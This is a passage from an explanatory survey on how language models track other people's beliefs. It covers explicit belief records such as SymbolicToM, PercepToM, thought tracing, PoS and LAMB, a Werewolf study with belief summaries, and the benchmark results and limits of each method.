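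GRAIL's rule forces it to act on its beliefs. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead showed agents a summary of likely roles and let them decide how to use it. Nine copies of a DeepSeek model played Werewolf, in which three werewolves try to kill the other six players. The good side includes a seer, who can check one player's role each night, and a witch, who can poison a player.

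A program kept each agent's beliefs about the other players' roles. After every claim, vote or death, it updated them by

log-odds after = log-odds before + weight × direction × credibility,

where the weight reflects the kind of event, the direction whether it points towards a role or away from it, and the credibility how far the agent trusts the source. If an agent gives a player a one-in-three chance of being a werewolf, an accusation that adds 0.7 raises it to about one in two. The researchers set these values by hand. (How such records work in general belongs to "Keeping a separate record of beliefs".)

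| Who sees the belief summaries | Games | Good side wins |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% |
| Only the good side | 150 | 25.3% |
| Only the werewolves | 150 | 31.3% |
| Everyone | 200 | 39.0% |

Showing everyone the summaries nearly doubled the good side's wins. The games with and without summaries used the same 200 random starting points. The good side won from 58 of these only with summaries and from 21 only without them, so the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance.

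It is much less clear that the good side won because it used the beliefs. The good side appeared to do better when only its enemies saw the summaries (31.3% against 25.3%), although that difference could be due to chance. Agents chose the player at the top of their list only about 21% of the time. That figure probably understates how much the good side used the list, since werewolves know who their teammates are and have good reason not to vote for them. When only the good side saw the summaries, the figure was 37%.

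The comparison without summaries is also flawed because its prompt kept the instructions about using beliefs but left out the beliefs, which may have made the agents play worse than they would with an ordinary prompt. Gao and colleagues propose a test in which agents see shuffled beliefs. If the good side won as often with shuffled beliefs as with the real ones, the content of the beliefs could not explain the result. The study did not vary written reasoning.

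The summaries most clearly changed how the witch used its poison. Without them, the witch used it in 29 of 200 games and killed someone on the good side 22 times. With them, it used the poison in 11 games and killed someone on the good side 4 times. It poisoned seven werewolves in each case, so the benefit came entirely from poisoning fewer good players.

Gao and colleagues then tried a prompt that pressed agents harder to follow the list. The good side won 29 of 80 games, down from 33 with the milder prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The stronger prompt raised the share of choices that matched the list only from 25% to 28%, so it was a poor test of whether following a weak signal does harm.

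There is still good reason to expect harm. When only the good side saw the summaries, the top suspect was a werewolf 49% of the time, compared with about 38% for a random guess. A villager who could identify a werewolf 60% of the time from the discussion would do worse by switching to the list.

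## Keeping a separate record of beliefs

A model that reasons in free text has to identify who perceived each event, update the right beliefs, retain them and use them to answer, all in one trace. Some systems move part of this work out of the trace by keeping a belief record, an explicit store of each participant's beliefs that a program or a separate prompt updates.

These systems also provide evidence about why models fail. If accuracy rises when beliefs are stored in a separate record, keeping track of them was part of the difficulty. But most of these systems also hide part of the story from the model, reword the question or use much more computation, and any of these changes could raise accuracy too.

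### A worked record for three people

The basic update rule is that an event changes only the entries of the people who perceived it. An entry for a nested belief changes only if everyone named in it perceived the event. Suppose Sally, Anne and Ben start in the same room:

| Event | Who perceives it | Marble | Sally believes | Anne believes | Ben believes | Anne thinks Ben believes | Ben thinks Sally believes |
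|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sally puts the marble in the basket | All three | Basket | Basket | Basket | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| 2. Sally leaves | All three | Basket | Basket | Basket | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| 3. Anne moves the marble to the box | Anne, Ben | Box | Basket | Box | Box | Box | Basket |
| 4. Anne leaves | Anne, Ben | Box | Basket | Box | Box | Box | Basket |
| 5. Ben moves the marble to the drawer | Ben | Drawer | Basket | Box | Drawer | Box | Basket |

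The last event changes only Ben's own belief. A program can answer "Where does Anne think Ben thinks the marble is?" just by reading the matching cell, which contains "box". A full second-order record would have four more columns, and the same rule would fill them in.

A single mistake about who was present can make several entries wrong. If the system misses Anne's departure, it will treat her as a witness to the fifth event and write "drawer" for her own belief, for what she thinks Ben believes and for what Ben thinks she believes. All three entries stay wrong until a later event overwrites them.

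The rule also fails when someone watches in secret, as Sally does at the window in the earlier example. In updating Sally's own entry, it would wrongly change the entry for what Anne thinks Sally believes.

### Graphs that a program updates

Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, automated this rule in a system called SymbolicToM. It keeps one graph of the real world and one for each person or chain of people, up to a chosen order of belief. The graphs link people, objects, containers and rooms. The system reads the story one sentence at a time:

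1. A language model states the result of the sentence. For "Bob then moves the celery to the box", the result is "The celery is in the box".
2. An extraction tool turns this result into a link between the celery and the box, and a program adds the link to the graph of the real world.
3. The program counts everyone connected to the new link as a witness. In practice, this means everyone in the room.
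4. It adds the link to the graph of every chain made up entirely of witnesses, and removes older links that a classifier judges to contradict the new sentence.

To answer "Where will Bob think that Alice will look for the celery?", the program selects the graph of what Bob thinks Alice believes. It gives the language model only the story sentences used to build that graph and changes the question to "Where is the celery?"

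Sclar and colleagues compared SymbolicToM with direct answers, not with written reasoning. On ToMi, SymbolicToM raised Davinci-2's accuracy by 38 points to 92%. The researchers also arranged the same kinds of event into three new sets of stories. A small GPT-3 model they trained on ToMi scored 98.5% on the original stories but 32% to 68% on the new sets. GPT-4 scored 100% on all three new sets with SymbolicToM and between 58% and 97% without it.

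On third-order questions, SymbolicToM raised GPT-4's accuracy from 26% to 100%, even though its graphs went only to the second order. The researchers suggest that the graphs helped by keeping the model away from events the characters had not witnessed. If so, some of the benefit comes from hiding events, as in the two-prompt SimToM method, rather than from recording beliefs.

### Lists of who perceived what

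Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, built a simpler system called PercepToM. A language model labels each sentence or line of dialogue with the people who perceived it. A program then deletes every line not labeled with the person the question is about, and the model answers from what remains. In one story, Lucas leaves the cellar before Ella moves some boots from a cupboard to a pantry. For a question about Lucas, the program deletes the move, so the boots are still in the cupboard in the version the model reads.

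The study also tested chain-of-thought prompting and SymbolicToM on the same ToMi questions, so all three methods can be compared. The table shows the percentage of questions that models from 2023 and 2024 answered correctly, with true-belief results before the slash and false-belief results after it.

| Model | Chain of thought | PercepToM | SymbolicToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 70.0 / 93.0 | 82.4 / 100 | 99.7 / 97.7 |
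| GPT-4o | 73.4 / 98.7 | 65.9 / 91.5 | 100 / 97.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 61.0 / 88.0 | 96.3 / 93.7 | 100 / 97.7 |
| Llama-3 70B | 64.4 / 90.0 | 71.3 / 74.4 | 100 / 97.7 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 56.7 / 63.0 | 72.7 / 96.4 | 100 / 97.7 |

SymbolicToM beat chain of thought by 13 to 39 points, averaged over both kinds of question. For the first four models, most of the gain came from true-belief questions, where written reasoning often leads models to answer that people don't know things they do know.

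All five models got the same false-belief score with SymbolicToM, so the choice of model hardly mattered. Before the model answers, the program removes everything the character missed and turns a question about a belief into one about a location. We therefore can't tell from the large gain how much of the original difficulty came from keeping the beliefs up to date. Jung and colleagues suggest that SymbolicToM does better than PercepToM on true beliefs because it rewords the question, while PercepToM leaves it unchanged.

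PercepToM's average was 10 to 25 points higher than chain of thought's for three of the models, but 7 points lower for GPT-4o and 4 points lower for Llama-3. It did better on FANToM's conversations. On sets of questions involving false beliefs, GPT-4o's all-questions score rose from 24.1% with chain of thought to 56.6% with PercepToM, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 7.9% to 30.6%. The other three models also improved, but none reached 15%.

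Another experiment in the study tested whether models can use a correct record when they are given one. The researchers gave the models the full FANToM conversations with a correct list of listeners beside every line. GPT-4o got only 0.6% of the false-belief sets right. When a program used the same lists to delete the lines that the character had missed, GPT-4o got 57.1% right. When the program used the model's own lists instead, it got 56.6% right, so errors in those lists barely lowered its score.

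GPT-4o could therefore tell who had heard each line, but it could not ignore the lines that a character had missed. Three of the other models showed a similar result, though Mixtral did not benefit from the deletion. The models had to answer without explanation in both conditions, so the experiment doesn't show whether written reasoning would have helped them use the lists.

### Several guesses about one mind

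A list of witnesses is enough when a person's beliefs follow directly from what they have seen. Sometimes a person's behaviour is the main evidence. If David opens one kitchen cabinet after another, he probably thinks that something he wants is in the kitchen, but an observer can't be sure what it is. In their 2025 study, Kim and colleagues handle this uncertainty with a method called thought tracing, which keeps several hypotheses about one person's mind:

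1. A language model divides the text into situations and the person's actions, and notes what the person perceived at each point.
2. It writes four hypotheses about what the person is thinking, all with equal weight.
3. After each new event, it updates every hypothesis and rates how likely the person's action would be if that hypothesis were true. The options run from "very likely" (around 90%) to "very unlikely" (below 10%).
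4. A program converts the ratings into weights that add up to 1. If a few hypotheses have most of the weight, it copies those and drops the weaker ones. If the hypotheses become too similar, the model rewords them.
5. The model summarises the weighted hypotheses at each point and adds the summaries to the text.

Suppose David walks into the kitchen. If this action has a likelihood of 90% under two of the hypotheses and 10% under the other two, their weights become 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. The weights depend only on the latest action. Earlier evidence is reflected in how the hypotheses are worded and which ones the program has kept.

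The model does all this before it receives the question. It can then answer directly or reason step by step with the summaries available. The table gives percentage scores for step-by-step reasoning with and without thought tracing. The tests are reworded ToMi stories, FANToM (using its all-questions score), and MMToM-QA, whose questions are about the beliefs and goals of someone searching a home.

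| Model | ToMi | FANToM | MMToM-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.0 → 74.3 | 40.7 → 54.7 | 56.0 → 69.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.3 → 61.5 | 17.0 → 45.3 | 51.0 → 64.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.5 → 77.0 | 11.3 → 17.0 | 47.0 → 58.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 67.8 → 76.0 | 1.9 → 32.1 | 41.5 → 53.0 |

This is the most direct evidence that a record helps beyond written reasoning alone, because the model reasons step by step in both conditions. But Llama's score on BigToM fell from 92.4% to 77.0%.

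Thought tracing also avoids much of the trade-off between accuracy on false-belief and true-belief questions. On ToMi, GPT-4o with thought tracing and a direct answer scored 8.5 points higher on false-belief questions than it did with chain of thought, and 9.5 points higher on true-belief questions. All four models improved on true-belief questions, and only Llama got worse on false-belief ones.

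The researchers then removed parts of the method. Without the notes on what the person perceived, GPT-4o's ToMi score fell by 16.2 points to 59.8%, almost the same as its 59.5% with a plain prompt. The other two models' scores also fell to within about a point of their plain-prompt results. Giving every hypothesis equal weight lowered scores by only two to four points. On these stories, nearly all the benefit came from working out who perceived what, rather than from weighing several hypotheses.

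The hypotheses can also be wrong. In MMToM-QA, a person may walk past the same object several times without touching it. The models often guessed that the person wanted that object, although someone who keeps searching is probably looking for something else.

### Teammates in different rooms

In a team, an agent needs a record of what it knows and what its teammates know. *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (2023) studied explicit belief states in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, in which agents find and defuse bombs. They must cut each bomb's wires in a specific colour sequence. In each round, an agent can move to another room, inspect a bomb in its current room or use one of its wire cutters. It can see only the contents of its current room and the agents' status.

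Under the update rule, when one agent inspects a bomb, its own entry for the bomb's sequence changes, but the entry for a teammate in another room should stay "unknown" until someone tells that teammate the sequence. An agent that gets this wrong may wait for help from a teammate who doesn't know what to do.

A bomb is worth ten points for each colour in its sequence, up to 90 points per mission. The researchers measured the team's score and the number of rounds it took. Both show how well the team worked, but neither measures belief tracking separately. Comparing each entry in the record with what the agents had seen or heard would test the record directly.

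### Records for long tasks

Newer work uses belief records to help agents with long tasks. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Progression of States (PoS). Its record has four parts: the relevant objects and their condition, the goal, what the agent still needs to find out, and what it still needs to do. Entries about the world include a source and a level of confidence.

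At each step, the agent chooses one open item from the lists and acts on it. It then uses the new observation to draft an update to the record. A checker, which runs on the same language model, looks for entries that conflict with the evidence or with each other, such as a microwave listed as both open and closed. The agent revises the draft before saving it.

PoS also watches for agents that keep acting without getting anywhere. It calculates a health score,

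*H* = 1 − *P* × max(*S*, *R*),

where *P* is the share of items open at the start of a recent stretch that are still open, *S* is the share of steps without progress, and *R* measures how often the same state has recurred. If every item is still open and eight of the last ten steps brought no progress, *H* is at most 0.2. PoS computes *H* for each of the two lists and uses the lower result. When it falls below a threshold, the system forbids the action that isn't working, breaks the repeating cycle or directs the agent back to its chosen item.

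The main comparison is between PoS and an agent that alternates between reasoning and acting while rereading its full history. The table shows their success rates in percent, with the full-history agent first.

| Test | Qwen3.7-Plus | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 62.7 → 88.8 | 81.3 → 94.0 | 93.3 → 97.0 |
| LOCA-Bench (tasks with long contexts) | 43.6 → 56.4 | 69.7 → 74.3 | 62.9 → 70.9 |
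| RCA-100 (causes of software failures) | 24.3 → 38.8 | 36.9 → 51.5 | 32.0 → 49.5 |
| ClinDiag (medical diagnosis) | 38.9 → 45.0 | 49.2 → 54.8 | 46.9 → 52.2 |

PoS improved every score, but the record alone doesn't explain all of the improvement. When Luo and colleagues removed the consistency check, the three models scored 44.6%, 67.4% and 62.7% on LOCA-Bench, about the same as with the full history or slightly worse. Without the check, then, the record gave almost no benefit on that test. On ClinDiag, removing the check changed scores by less than one point. Removing the system for detecting and escaping dead ends lowered Qwen's ALFWorld score from 88.8% to 73.1%.

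Extra computation may also explain part of the gain. On RCA-100 with Qwen, PoS used about 1.8 million tokens per case, five times as many as the full-history agent. The part of the system that chose actions used 21% fewer tokens than before, and the rest of the 1.8 million went into writing and checking the record.

### A record made of numbers

*LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the record as lists of numbers that the model learns to interpret, instead of text. In one example, an agent searching for a laptop has ruled out the dresser, but the laptop could still be on the bed, in a drawer or on a shelf. LAMB stores what these possibilities have in common once and uses eight further components, each with a weight, for competing hypotheses. The record takes up the same space in the prompt as 12 tokens, however long the task lasts.

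After each action, LAMB checks how well every hypothesis predicted the result. For hypothesis *i*, the evidence is

*ε*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ − mean of all *ℓ*,

where *ℓ*ᵢ is the logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis gave to what actually happened. A positive value means that it predicted the result better than average. A trained network uses these values to revise the hypotheses and then calculates new weights. The model reads each hypothesis separately, because averaging "on the bed" and "in a drawer" would produce something that matches neither.

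Ding and colleagues trained LAMB on top of Qwen3-8B. LAMB completed 92.5% of ALFWorld tasks within 30 actions and 83.5% of tasks in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. The same base model, trained to work from its full history, completed 62.5% and 40.5%. PABU, a trained agent that keeps its record as text, completed 86.5% and 61.5%.

These comparisons don't test written reasoning. On ALFWorld, the untrained Qwen3-8B wrote only about 16 tokens per action, which leaves little room for reasoning. LAMB's training also used facts about the simulated world that the agent can't see when it acts. Without this extra supervision, LAMB's ALFWorld score fell to 86.5%.

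LAMB's performance depends heavily on how it organises its record. Replacing the record with 12 unstructured components lowered the ALFWorld score to 46.5%, well below the 80.0% the model scored with no record. Removing the separate hypotheses lowered the score to 86.0%, and removing the shared part lowered it to 91.5%.

LAMB also kept track of failures better than PABU. On ALFWorld, about 20% of PABU's actions repeated something that had recently failed, while none of LAMB's did. The researchers suggest that text summaries often record an action but not whether or why it failed. But LAMB's format doesn't let a person open the record and correct it.

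Both PoS and LAMB mostly track the state of the task rather than other people's beliefs. They have to track where the laptop is, and nobody in these tests has a false belief about it. PoS could in principle store "Sally believes the marble is in the basket" as part of Sally's condition. But its checker looks for entries that conflict with the evidence, so it would have to recognise that this entry can be correct even though the marble is in the box. None of the four tests measures whether the checker can do this.

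### Where records fail

A record's quality depends on the system that fills it in. Jung and colleagues checked 50 of SymbolicToM's outputs by hand and found two recurring errors. SymbolicToM treated private opinions, such as "Olivia loves the skirt", as if everyone in the room had perceived them, and it listed no witnesses for some sentences about where an object was. Sclar and colleagues found that rewording ToMi's sentences caused more errors in adding and removing links, although SymbolicToM still did better than direct answers on belief questions.

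Accuracy can fall when a language model keeps the record of beliefs without a separate program. Saxena and colleagues imitated SymbolicToM by prompting a model twice, first to list everyone's beliefs and then to answer from that list. On Hi-ToM, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about six points but lowered GPT-oss-20B's by about seven. No program enforced the update rule, so this result isn't evidence against the original system.

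Even a correct record may not be enough. On DynToM, which asks how a character's mental states change over five scenes, Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table with the correct belief, emotion, intention and action for each scene. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 42.2% with this table and 38.4% with one it had filled in itself. Llama scored 22.0% and 20.8%, and GPT-oss-20B scored close to chance with either table. These small models had trouble both collecting the information and using it. They chose their answers without writing out any reasoning, though doing so might have helped them compare the scenes.

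Some designs also fit one test too closely. Jung and colleagues did not run SymbolicToM on FANToM because its procedure depends on ToMi's format. Under its rule, anyone who enters a room learns every fact about it in the world graph. This suits ToMi, whose stories assume that people can observe everything in the room. Taken literally, the rule would give the wrong answer for the original Sally-Anne story, because Sally would learn that the marble was in the box as soon as she walked back in.

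A system can even match ToMi's answer key where people don't. In one story, Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen, and Oliver then moves an object. When Oliver moved a hat to a box, 80% of people agreed with the key that Ethan had missed the move. Only 20% agreed when he moved an apple to a pantry, presumably because they assumed the pantry was in the kitchen, where Ethan could see the move.

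Keeping separate belief records takes more memory and computation as the number of people and the depth of nesting increase. SymbolicToM's memory use grows exponentially with the order of belief, as expected from the count of nested beliefs in the theory section. A system that reads the question first can build just the graph it needs, but an agent in a conversation doesn't know what it will have to answer later. Thought tracing follows one person at a time, so tracking a group requires repeating the process for each member.

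Stronger models may need less help, at least on easier tasks. On ALFWorld, PoS added 26 points for Qwen3.7-Plus but only 4 for GLM-5.3, which already succeeded 93% of the time without it. Gemini 3 Flash, working from its full history, scored 97.5% on the same test, five points more than LAMB. But on RCA-100, where all three models had much more room to improve, PoS added 14 to 18 points for each. Recent models can also benefit on questions about beliefs. GPT-5.4 did better on FANToM when Lei and colleagues' system reconstructed what each person had observed.
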